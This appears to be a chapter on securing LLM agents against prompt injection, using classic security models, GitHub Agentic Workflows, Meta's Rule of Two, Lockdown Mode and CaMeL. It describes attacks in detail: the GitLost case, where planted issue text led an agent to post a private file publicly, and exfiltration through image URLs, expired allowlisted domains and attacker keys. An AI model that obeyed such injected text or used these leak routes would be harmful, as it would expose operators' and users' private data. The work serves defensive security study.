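Two computer security models from the 1970s show what restricting changes can and can't protect. At MITRE, an American research organisation, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for keeping secrets, and Kenneth Biba developed one for integrity, which means protecting trusted data from untrusted sources.

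Both models give every program and every piece of data a level. Let m be a program and o an object such as a file. Let s be the secrecy level and i the integrity level, with a higher i meaning more trustworthy. Bell and LaPadula's two main rules are:

m may read o only if s(m) ≥ s(o)

m may write to o only if s(o) ≥ s(m)

The first rule keeps a program from reading secrets above its level. The second keeps a program that may know secrets from writing them where people with a lower clearance can look. Biba's strict policy turns both inequalities around:

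m may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(m)

m may write to o only if i(m) ≥ i(o)

Under these rules, a trusted program can't read untrustworthy data, and an untrusted program can't alter trustworthy data. A triage model has to read text from strangers, so it must have a low integrity level, which prevents it from writing to anything trusted.

Biba also described looser policies. In the low-water-mark policy, a program m may read anything, but after it reads an object o, its level drops to min(i(m), i(o)). A bot would start out trusted and fall to the stranger's level when it read the issue. This closely resembles Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, which takes effect once the agent has taken in untrusted input. In the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level, and the rules restrict only its writes.

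The ring policy is nearly the same as restricting changes rather than reading. A known weakness is that a trusted program can read bad data, keep its trusted status, and pass it on to others. The policy is therefore safe for a triage bot only if the operator classes the bot as untrusted from the start.

The path through Cline's cache breaks Biba's strict rules. The nightly release job needed a high integrity level, but it read from an unprotected cache that the triage job, which handled strangers' text, could write to. The triage credential protected only the code. Khan's advice that release jobs shouldn't load cached files in effect applies Biba's rule about reading to the release job instead of the bot.

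Suppose the issue bot in the running example has read a stranger's issue and a file from a private repository. Its integrity level is low because of the issue, and its secrecy level is high because of the file. Labels count as trusted because other software may act on them, but comments don't, since anyone can post one.

| What the bot tries to do next | Biba's integrity rule | Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule |
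|---|---|---|
| Change the private code | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Label the public issue | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Comment on the public issue | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Save a private note marked as unverified | Allows it | Allows it |

An operator who restricts only harmful changes protects integrity but not confidentiality. This rule permits a public comment, because the comment damages nothing and readers have no reason to trust it more than other comments. But posting it both changes the issue and discloses the comment's contents to everyone, which is how the GitLost attack got its data out. *GitInject* (2026) describes another workflow, built on Cline's assistant, in which any user could invoke the agent on an issue and have it expose the owner's private repositories to everyone who could read that issue.

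A restriction can also protect confidentiality without protecting integrity. Beurer-Kellner et al. consider an email assistant that may write to colleagues without asking, on the theory that mail inside the organisation is safe. This keeps secrets inside, but an injection could still make the assistant email a colleague asking them to approve something dangerous.

Both columns forbid applying the label, so a bot that strictly followed the two models couldn't do its most basic job. To allow for this, Bell and LaPadula let certain trusted programs break the writing rule. In triage, the trusted program is the ordinary code that checks and applies the label.

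The secrecy column matters only because the bot read a private file. If it had read only public code and public issues, its secrecy level would have stayed low, and Bell and LaPadula's rule would have allowed both the label and the comment. Restricting changes is enough to prevent leaks only when the bot can't reach anything secret, including the keys on the machine it runs on. If the bot needs private code to explain a public bug, one option, shown in the last row of the table, is for it to leave its findings in a private note that the maintainers treat as unverified, while a separate bot that has never seen the private code answers the stranger.

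## A read-only agent with vetted writes: GitHub Agentic Workflows

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can read a repository but can't change it, and separate jobs carry out the changes it proposes. The operator writes the instructions in plain English in a Markdown file. Settings at the top of the file specify which event starts the agent, what permissions it has and what kinds of change it may propose. A compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, the compiler rejects any file that gives the agent write permissions.

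GitHub's *Security Architecture* divides the protections into three layers, each with its own assumptions. The lowest layer isolates programs from one another, even if an attacker runs arbitrary code next to the agent. This isolation depends on the hardware, the operating system and a few trusted components having no exploitable flaws. The configuration layer sets which programs run, what they can connect to and which credentials they receive, so it depends on the operator choosing the right settings. The planning layer splits a run into stages and checks what passes between them, but it can't make up for a credential that was too broad. GitHub leaves covert channels, such as the time a bot takes to label an issue, out of scope.

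### Before the agent starts

Suppose the issue bot from the running example uses this system, and a stranger opens an issue. The first job checks the role of whoever triggered the run and can stop the run. A bot that triages strangers' issues has to let their runs through, so this check gives it little protection.

The second job cleans the issue's text. It removes links to sites outside the operator's list, strips control characters and truncates very long texts. It puts user names in code formatting so the bot doesn't notify people by repeating them. It also converts the angle brackets of HTML tags to parentheses. The words inside a hidden HTML comment therefore still reach the model.

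These steps help against attacks that depend on markup, links or special characters. A request in ordinary English passes through unchanged.

### Inside the container

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the machine's files and network. In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, all programs can read the same environment variables and configuration files, so GitHub moved the credentials and network controls into separate trusted containers.

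A firewall lets the agent reach only sites on the operator's list. The issue bot needs almost no sites, but an agent that builds software may need many. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change to the system's own code, includes results from an automated test run in which the firewall blocked a server that supplies packages for the Go programming language. The build failed, presumably for that reason.

The agent sends its requests to the language model through a proxy, which holds the model key. The flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code Action exposed a key in the agent's process, so the same method would find no model key here. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the container. An attacker who took over the container could probably run up the operator's bill, but couldn't take the key and use it elsewhere.

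A gateway holds the credentials for the agent's other tools, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. When the agent searches old issues, the gateway passes the request to GitHub's MCP server, which can run in a read-only mode. The gateway can also block tools the operator hasn't listed and remove results written by untrusted authors. It can't determine whether the operator should have granted access to a particular repository.

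### Sharing the machine's files

GitHub writes that agents without secrets require "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". An agent that works on code needs compilers, interpreters and scripts. Installing them all in the agent's container would repeat setup work that GitHub Actions already does and require the firewall to allow downloads from more sites.

Instead, the agent uses the copies already on the machine. In March 2026, GitHub described a system that makes the machine's whole file system visible inside the container as read-only, covers selected folders with empty ones, and confines the agent to that view. The agent can then run the machine's copy of Python but not alter it. GitHub's architecture document describes a somewhat different setup, in which only some system folders are visible and the agent can change files in the home and temporary folders.

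This compromise matters more for a bot that reproduces bugs than for one that labels issues, which hardly needs a compiler. Like any blocklist, it also leaves unlisted folders exposed. The firewall makes it harder to send a secret from one of those folders to an outside server, but the bot could still put the secret in a comment.

### Holding back the writes

To label the issue, the agent calls a tool that only adds a line to a file. This is a staged write, a change that the model proposes and a separate component checks and carries out. Nothing happens on GitHub until the agent has finished. Other jobs then collect the file and process it with credentials that the agent never had.

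In the first check, a detection job gives another model the proposed changes and the workflow's original context, and the model looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. It can't change anything or look at the live repository. Since it reads text written under a stranger's influence, an injection could mislead it as well.

According to GitHub's architecture document, no change goes ahead unless the detection model gives a "safe" verdict. But operators can run the job in a mode that only warns. In one run recorded in GitHub's code change, the model produced no result, and the system requested a manual review but still created a pull request.

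The remaining checks are ordinary code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires them in this order:

1. Check that each proposed change has the right structure for its type.
2. Count the changes of each type, and reject the batch if there are too many.
3. Clean the text.
4. Remove links to sites that the operator hasn't permitted, if the operator has set a list.
5. Check the target repository. Unless the operator lists others, the bot can write only to the repository that holds the workflow.
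6. Replace temporary references with real ones, for example when a comment belongs to an issue that the agent has only just proposed.
7. Carry out the change.

Least privilege applies to the jobs that carry out changes too, so a job that posts comments shouldn't have permission to edit code.

Suppose the operator allows one label from a fixed list and one comment. If an injection gets the agent to propose 50 comments, the count check rejects them. The agent also has no tool for proposing code changes. Free text remains the weak point, because a single comment containing a false statement or a paragraph from a private file can pass every check. The specification lists part of this as a remaining risk.

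The specification also covers notes that an agent saves for later runs. It assigns each run a trust level based on the workflow's settings, and runs at a higher level never load notes saved at a lower one. The specification attributes this rule to Bell and LaPadula, but it's Biba's, since it protects integrity. The rule doesn't help much when one triage bot handles every stranger's issue with the same settings, because all its runs then share notes.

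### How GitLost got through

Noma Security's GitLost attack leaked a private file without breaking into any of these components. mcp.directory's *GitLost* dates Noma's post to 6 July 2026 and reproduces the settings from the company's public demonstration. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its declared permissions were read-only, and the only change it could propose was a comment. GitHub's MCP server ran in read-only mode, but the researchers had separately supplied a token that could also read a private repository they had set up.

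They then opened an issue in the public repository that looked like a list of follow-up items from a sales executive. The list included a question about a file in the public repository and another about the same file in the private one. The researchers assigned the issue themselves, whereas a real attacker would have had to wait for the organisation to assign it. The agent answered the whole list in the public thread and included the private file's contents. The file was only a two-line README, but the agent could have read anything else the token covered.

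Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request for the private file on its own, but complied when one added word made the request look like part of the existing task. mcp.directory instead describes the added word as bypassing the detection job. The first account better fits Noma's description, in which the model reframed its output instead of refusing. Expert Insights also identifies the agent as GitHub Copilot, although the published settings specify Claude Opus 4.6.

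If the detection job was blocking unsafe output, it must have approved the comment too. A short README with no keys or code looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know it's private, and the detection model couldn't look at the repository to find out.

| Protection | What it is meant to stop | What happened in GitLost |
|---|---|---|
| Text cleaning | Hidden markup, links and special characters | The request was in plain English |
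| Firewall | Contact with outside servers | The data left through GitHub itself |
| Key proxy and tool gateway | Theft of credentials | They worked, since no credential leaked |
| Read-only mode | Direct changes by the agent | It worked, since the private repository didn't change |
| Token scope | Reading the wrong repositories | The researchers had included the private repository |
| Checks on staged writes | Forbidden types, numbers and targets | The agent proposed one permitted comment in the workflow's own repository |
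| Secret scanning | Leaked keys | The file contained none |
| Detection job | Suspicious content | If it was blocking, it approved the comment |

The ordinary code checked where the comment was going, but not where its contents had come from. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledged this gap before Noma's disclosure. It explains that the system labelled data from private repositories but didn't yet stop that data from leaving, so the filter on authors "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

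GitHub Next also gives a rule that would close the gap. Each agent and each piece of data has a set of secrecy tags that record which private repositories are involved. Let S(a) be the agent's tags and S(o) the tags of whatever it wants to read or write. Then

a may read o only if S(o) ⊆ S(a)

a may write to o only if S(a) ⊆ S(o)

This is Bell and LaPadula's model with sets instead of levels. To read the private README, Noma's agent would have needed that repository's tag. A public thread has no tags, so the second rule would have stopped an agent with that tag from commenting there. The operator would have had to choose between letting the agent read the private repository and letting it answer in public.

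The demonstration's settings included a guard on writes, but it accepted everything. In an earlier code change, GitHub had made this setting automatic for operators who let the agent read "all" repositories or all "public" ones. Operators who list particular repositories get a narrower rule for writes.

### Flaw or misconfiguration?

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents GitLost as a security defect in GitHub's product, while the Expert Insights headline attributes it to a misconfigured agent.

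Several developers commenting on Noma's demonstration argued that the problem was misconfiguration. The workflow's own permissions didn't cover the private repository. The developers pointed out that Noma had chosen to add the personal access token that GitHub requires for reading other repositories, even though GitHub advises operators in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. One commenter on Hacker News compared the setup to giving an ordinary automated job access to secrets and running it on code submitted by strangers.

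They are right about the demonstration, and some descriptions of the attack are too broad. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* quotes Noma's Sasi Levi as saying that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that uses Agentic Workflows, and wait. The attack works only if the organisation has a workflow that reads the issue, can read private repositories and can reply in public.

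mcp.directory replies that a demonstration always has to create the conditions it is demonstrating. It expects that some real organisations have tokens this broad, because one token for everything is convenient, but it has no figures.

A stronger reason to call GitLost a flaw is that GitHub supports reading across repositories and designed the system on the assumption that an agent may turn hostile. Operators could reasonably expect a system that vets every write to detect private text being sent to a public thread. The leak required an operator's mistake, but the system already labelled private data and could have used those labels to catch the mistake.

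The danger was also well known by then. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs had shown that an issue planted in a public repository could get an assistant to collect data from its user's private repositories. The assistant used GitHub's MCP server, which let it read every repository the user could access and publish what it found by opening pull requests. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* describes attacks on people who ask an assistant such as Claude Desktop to review public issues. Noma's attack needed no such request, because the workflow started automatically once someone assigned the issue. GitHub had also removed the agent's direct write access by the time of Noma's attack, but the agent could still publish the data through a staged comment.

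Noma informed GitHub before publishing, according to Expert Insights. The Next Web reported that Noma proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not yet added, and that GitHub didn't answer The Register's questions. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure, but Noma maintained that the underlying design flaw was still there.

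### Limiting the token

According to InfoQ, Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and limiting what they can disclose in public. The simplest way to restrict permissions is to use a token that covers only the public repository. GitHub's automatic token already has this limit, so the operator only has to avoid replacing it with a broader one. A token with this limit would have prevented GitLost no matter how the model responded.

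The issue bot would lose little, though it couldn't trace a public bug into private code or find a duplicate in a private tracker. An operator who needs either ability can supply a broader token and use the `repos` setting to restrict the agent to named repositories. GitHub Next explains that this setting can only narrow a token's access. An attacker could still get data from any private repository on the list.

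If the agent must have a broad token, mcp.directory suggests an alert whenever the agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. The system holds the agent's comment until the agent has finished, so a quick response to the alert might stop the comment from being posted.

### Filtering by author

The gateway can also hide GitHub content from the agent according to who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. The operator sets the lowest level of trust that the agent may read:

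| Lowest level | What the agent can read | Effect on the issue bot |
|---|---|---|
| `merged` | Changes that maintainers have accepted into the project | It can't read any issues |
| `approved` | Also content from owners, members and collaborators | It can read only insiders' issues |
| `unapproved` | Also content from outside contributors, including first-time ones | It misses reports from people with no history |
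| `none` | Also content from everyone else, except blocked users | It can read every report |

On public repositories the default is `approved`, which shuts out most of the people that public triage is for. GitHub's advice on changing it is inconsistent. GitHub Next suggests `unapproved` for triage, to exclude newcomers while letting regular contributors through. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining repositories automatically, recommends a triage bot that reads everything, including content from untrusted users, "so nothing is silently ignored", and runs agents that can change code only after the bot has sorted the input. Letting the bot read everything suits triage better, because someone reporting their first bug may have no history with the project.

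Maintainers can let an individual issue through by adding an approval label or an emoji reaction, but then a person has to look at the issue first, which is work the bot was supposed to save. Approval labels can also be misused. One of GitHub Next's examples treats `triaged` as an approval label, and a triage bot might well have permission to apply it. If the filter doesn't check who applied the label, a hostile issue could cause the bot to apply it and so approve the issue for more powerful agents. This attack hasn't been reported, but the possibility is worth testing for.

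Author filtering might have kept a stranger's issue away from the agent in GitLost, but it wouldn't have protected the private file. The filter rates everything in a private repository as `approved`, because the rating reflects whether the agent can trust the content, not who may see it. An attacker could also get past the `unapproved` level by first making a small, useful contribution.

### Rules based on visibility

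GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would add controls based on whether data is public or private. On 12 July, six days after Noma's disclosure, it merged the code change whose test runs appear above. The change lets operators opt out of two protections, which implies both normally apply. One restricts the agent's GitHub tools to public repositories, and the other checks the visibility of a write's destination. They closely resemble the two secrecy rules GitHub Next describes, and either protection would probably have stopped GitLost.

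Code can keep a private file from reaching the model, or keep the model's reply from reaching a public thread. The Next Web reported that GitLost has no code fix, but that is true only of the injection itself.

These protections are less useful to an organisation that wants its bot to consult private code. If the bot reads private code to find out whether the next release fixes a user's bug, a rule based on visibility would block it from commenting with the answer, even though the comment may reveal nothing sensitive. The operator can switch off both protections except in strict mode, which still lets the operator exempt particular tools from the check on where writes go.

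Distinguishing only between public and private is also too coarse to catch some leaks, because it treats a private repository that only the legal team can read the same as one that all employees can read. The secrecy tags could distinguish the two because each private repository has its own tag.

The rest of the design is still in place. As of October 2026, GitHub's documentation described agents as having read-only permissions by default and making changes through staged writes. The specification for those writes was at version 1.29.8, which GitHub labels a working draft. An operator who relies on the visibility rules should check that the installed version enforces them. One way is to put a harmless marker in a private test repository and ask the agent for it in a public issue.

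## Withholding one of three powers: private data, untrusted text, a way out

GitLost worked because one agent could read a stranger's issue, open a private repository and post in public. A year earlier, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) had warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry stolen data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the private data.

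The theft needs all three powers. Untrusted text brings in the attacker's instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication lets the data out. If the operator removes any one of them, the theft fails no matter how badly the model behaves. The operator can also check for each power by looking at the agent's tools and credentials, without predicting how the model will respond to future inputs.

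Filters don't offer the same certainty as withholding a power. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and at least one of 50 with probability 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than this.

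Operators can also assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison worries most about people who connect tools from different suppliers through MCP, because no supplier controls the combination. Even a single email tool that can read and send gives the model all three powers: private messages, text from anyone who knows the address, and a way to send the messages on.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

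- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three powers in one session shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. The operator could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real mailbox. Alternatively, the assistant could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An operator can therefore withhold the power to communicate externally and still let a triage bot leave a note for the maintainers.

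An agent can also switch from one permitted pair to another during a session. Meta describes an agent that browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently gives up external communication before accessing them. The issue bot could ask the stranger for missing details, lose its comment tool, and then read private code and write a note for the maintainers. It couldn't safely get the comment tool back in the same session, because the private code would still be in the model's context. A new session would solve this only if the bot carried over nothing from the old one, not even a saved summary.

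### Where the rules differ

The trifecta, the Rule of Two and a ban on mutation overlap, but each forbids something different. Let U stand for reading untrusted text, P for access to private data, S for access to sensitive systems, E for communicating externally and W for changing state. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", these are the agents each rule forbids:

Trifecta: U ∧ P ∧ E

Rule of Two: U ∧ (P ∨ S) ∧ (E ∨ W)

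Ban on mutation: W

The Rule of Two forbids four combinations: U ∧ P ∧ E, U ∧ P ∧ W, U ∧ S ∧ E and U ∧ S ∧ W. The first is the trifecta, so an agent that obeys the rule also avoids the trifecta, but an agent can avoid the trifecta and still break the rule. A ban on mutation is stricter than both in that it applies even to an agent that reads only trusted text, but weaker in that it doesn't restrict E.

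Four bots that all read strangers' issues illustrate the differences. Under the Rule of Two, "forbids" means the bot can't act without approval.

| What else the bot can do | Trifecta | Rule of Two | Ban on mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private code and fetch any web page | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Read and edit private code, with no contact outside | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Publish releases, with no access to private data | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
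| Read public code and label public issues | Allows | Allows, unless the issue tracker counts as a sensitive system | Forbids |

A bot that reads private code and fetches web pages can leak everything it reads without changing anything in the operator's systems. A stranger could use a bot that edits private code to plant a flaw in the product, even though that bot leaks nothing.

### Damage without private data

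Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed Meta's rule because his own rule covers only data theft, and he thinks other injection attacks can be nastier. He also noticed a problem with Meta's diagram, which marked every overlap of two properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage even without access to private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

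Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without that property can freely change systems and communicate with them, but only if those systems don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the operator must still decide which systems are sensitive. Suppose the issue bot can read only public code but can label and close public issues. If the issue tracker counts as sensitive, the bot has all three properties and a person has to approve every label. If it doesn't, the bot may act alone, and an attacker can still plant a duplicate that causes it to close somebody else's report.

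Operators can also misjudge what is sensitive. Someone applying the Rule of Two to Cline's triage bot could have rated it lower risk if they hadn't noticed that a release job loaded files from the same cache.

Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two doesn't address some "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. That ranking seems reasonable for an email assistant, but in security triage the response is the verdict. A completely isolated alert classifier has only one of the three properties, when the rule allows two, and injected text can still make it label an intrusion as harmless.

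### The eight combinations

An operator can grant or withhold each of the three powers, which gives 2³ = 8 designs. In the table below, a way out is anything an outsider can see or receive, so it includes a public label but not a note that only staff can read. A bot without private data works from public code and public issues.

| Private data | Untrusted text | Way out | A triage design | Harm that remains |
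|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Sorts maintainers' own reports on a staff-only board | Ordinary mistakes |
| Yes | No | No | Traces staff reports through private code and notes the likely cause | Ordinary mistakes; staff may see data meant for other teams |
| No | Yes | No | Suggests labels for strangers' issues on a staff-only board | False verdicts |
| No | No | Yes | Labels the public issues that maintainers open | Ordinary mistakes, in public |
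| Yes | Yes | No | Compares strangers' issues with private code and leaves a note for staff | False verdicts; unwanted changes to internal systems if it can write to them |
| Yes | No | Yes | Answers maintainers' public issues using private code | Accidental disclosure, with no attacker involved |
| No | Yes | Yes | Labels and answers strangers' issues using public code | False verdicts, misleading comments and unwanted changes |
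| Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers strangers' issues using private code | All of these, plus deliberate theft of private data |

Designs that withhold untrusted text are of little use for public triage, where the input is strangers' reports. They are also harder to achieve than they look, because even a maintainer's report may include a customer's email or a log line that an intruder wrote.

If the bot has to read strangers' issues, the operator can prevent theft by withholding either private data or a way to send it out. The bot can still give false verdicts in both cases. Each choice limits the bot differently, so the better one depends on which limitation matters less.

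### Lockdown Mode and the price of closing the way out

Willison wrote in September 2025 that the way out is usually the easiest of the three powers to remove, and in June 2026 he called it "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. This is plausible for a personal assistant. People connect their mail and files so that the assistant can use them, and much of what they want it to read comes from other people, but they rarely need it to contact an unfamiliar server.

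Past fixes give the claim some support. Willison's original post lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which such attacks affected a product, three of them involving ChatGPT or its features. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks he had seen, usually by blocking the route the data had taken. But blocking one reported route restricts an agent much less than removing its ability to communicate, and it leaves the other routes open.

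OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a better test because it restricts many routes at once. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as an optional setting for organisations, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It switches features off according to fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This should defeat the attack in which Claude spelled out a user's details by following links, because the attacker's server would have no record of which pages the model chose. The drawback is that search results may be old or missing.

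Other losses are larger. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting disables Deep Research and Agent Mode. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files to analyse, and users can't give network access to code written in its Canvas editor. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps if they conflict with its protections, so users lose the personal finance and shopping features.

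Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that, when the personal version appeared, ChatGPT could still use data it had already copied from a connected service, because searching the copy sends no live request. Stored web pages work the same way. The system fetches the material before the model has seen anything secret, so the model's later choices send nothing outside.

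In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files and share conversations, and ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier ones. The setting doesn't change network access for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers set Codex's permitted sites and request types separately. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps stay available. Injections can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored page and make its answer wrong. OpenAI says the setting isn't guaranteed to prevent all data leaks.

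Willison's claim holds when the three powers are compared. Without private data, ChatGPT would have to work without the user's files and conversations, and without untrusted text it would have to stop reading the web and other people's documents. Either would take away more than Lockdown Mode does. But closing the way out is still a significant loss, because it disables the features that let ChatGPT act on a user's behalf. OpenAI says the setting isn't meant for everyone and leaves it off by default. There seems to be no published measurement of how many tasks users can no longer complete with it on, so the size of the loss is a matter of judgement.

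### Images and permitted domains

Closing the way out also requires finding the routes by which data can leave, and some don't involve any request by the model. If a model following injected instructions writes an image address containing private data into a message, the reader's browser or email program sends the data when it fetches the image.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, had this weakness in May 2026. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison explains that these emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. The agent could also obtain OneDrive links that let anyone with the link download a file without logging in. Leaking one short link could expose a whole file, even if the image address could hold little data.

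A staff-only note from a triage bot can leak in the same way. Suppose the bot compares a stranger's issue with private code and writes its findings on an internal board. If the board displays external images, opening the note may send part of the private code to the stranger's server. Clicking a link in the note can do the same. The operator can prevent this by displaying notes as plain text, or by having ordinary code remove images and links first. Staff lose little, since a triage note rarely needs an image from an unknown server.

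Many applications instead load images only from permitted domains. Salesforce did this for its Agentforce agent, but its list became unsafe without anyone changing it, because the registration of one listed domain had expired. In the web-form attack described earlier, known as ForcedLeak, researchers from Noma Security registered that domain, so the image request went to their server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

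An attacker can also receive data through a domain that belongs to the company the operator intended. In the Claude Cowork attack described earlier, the network rule allowed the upload because the files were going to Anthropic, but the attacker's key sent them to the attacker's account. A proxy that replaced any key in the request with the user's own would have blocked this version of the attack by sending the files to the user's account instead. GitHub has the same problem for a bot that works there, since anyone can create a repository on it.

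A system built to contain the model can still have an exit its designers missed. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) disclosed a path to the public internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Check Point also found that page previews could leak data despite Lockdown Mode, a flaw OpenAI fixed on 18 September.

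Removing private data is more reliable than closing exits because the operator doesn't have to find every exit. A bot with no secrets can't leak any through an exit the operator missed. Secrets can also turn up in unexpected places, as the key in Claude Code Action's process did, but there are usually fewer places to look.

### When the answer is public

ChatGPT's main output goes to the person whose data it has been reading, so Lockdown Mode can leave that output alone and close the other routes by which data could leave. The issue bot's main output is public, so whoever wrote the issue can read it too. Closing the way out would stop the bot from answering, which would defeat much of its purpose.

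OpenAI also advises administrators against letting Lockdown Mode users make changes through an app, even a trusted one, unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious actor won't see the result. A comment on a public issue can't meet that condition because anyone can read it.

The operator could narrow the public output instead of closing it. If the bot reads private code but can only choose one of 16 stock replies, each issue can leak at most 4 bits. As with labels, a stranger can still use each issue to ask one small question about the code, so whether this is acceptable depends on what the code would reveal.

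The issue bot can do without access to private data more easily than the other two powers, because its five jobs rarely need it. But the operator has to remove all private data, including keys on the machine and notes saved from earlier work on private code.

A support desk can't make the same choice, because a customer who asks why a refund is late wants an answer based on their order. The order is private, but that customer is allowed to see it. If ordinary code identifies the customer from their login and gives the model only that customer's records, an injection in the ticket can't extract anyone else's. The code shouldn't take the identity from the ticket's text, because an attacker could write another customer's name there.

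With this arrangement, the operator still has to remove external images and unapproved links from replies, even though each reply goes only to the right person. A customer's record may contain text from somebody else, such as a seller's note about the order. An injection in that note could make the bot add an image to its reply, and the customer's browser would send details of the order to the seller's server when it loaded the image.

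Willison's advice suits security alerts much better. The model needs private logs and has to read what intruders wrote, but its verdict goes to analysts inside the organisation, so the operator can usually remove the way out without affecting triage. The most likely loss is live lookups, such as asking an outside service whether a web address is known to be malicious. The operator could replace many of those with a regularly downloaded list, which would miss the newest addresses.

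## Letting the model read while limiting what the text can influence

Withholding a power is all-or-nothing, since the issue bot either can open private code or can't. Other designs let an agent keep all three powers but limit which of its actions a piece of text can affect. These designs assume that some injections will succeed, so they use ordinary software to set in advance what a hijacked model can change.

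### Five designs, from strictest to loosest

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several design patterns of this kind. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A support bot might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing the customer to the password settings. Text in the order records can't influence the model because the model never reads them. A triage bot that reads one issue and picks one of eight labels is also an action selector, but the issue comes from a stranger, who can still influence which label the model picks.

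The map-reduce pattern gives each untrusted document to a separate model instance with no dangerous tools. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or a second model does so after code has checked the form of each answer, for example that it is a number. To find duplicates of a new issue, a separate instance could compare it with each candidate old issue and answer yes or no. Someone who plants text in an old issue can then change only the answer about that issue, but the author of the new issue can change all the answers, because every instance reads it.

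Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which it passes to a quarantined model. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then have an email sent to an address stored in the variable without seeing the address. An injection can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the variable's contents, including the address.

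A plan-then-execute agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, then carries them out in order. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email, and it already names the recipient. Text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or redirect the email, but it can change what the email says. This pattern is looser than the dual-model pattern because the model that fills in the later details has read the untrusted text.

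CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, takes the loosest of the five approaches. A privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the trusted request. The program can call tools, branch, and ask a quarantined model to extract values from untrusted text. The text can alter those values and, through them, affect which branch runs, but it can't add new branches to the program.

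A triage tool gets the same request from its operator for every item, whereas an assistant gets a new request each time and needs a model to do the planning. The triage tool's operator can therefore write the plan or the program once, check it, and do without a privileged model. Datadog's engineers published a workflow for labelling pull requests that works this way.

### Protecting the data as well as the plan

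A fixed plan can still do harm if the data is bad. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends a message to that address. If a stranger has posted a false address, the stranger gets the message, even though the program ran exactly as written.

CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the arguments and allows or refuses the call. The operator could require, for instance, that a recipient's address come from the company directory.

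CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security team whose rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL finds out only at the end, after it has paid for all the analysis. Other rules don't concern any single call, such as a rule that every ticket must end up resolved or escalated. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, turns the program into a model with a finite number of states and checks every path through it before running anything. The first rule then becomes

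Always( isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host) )

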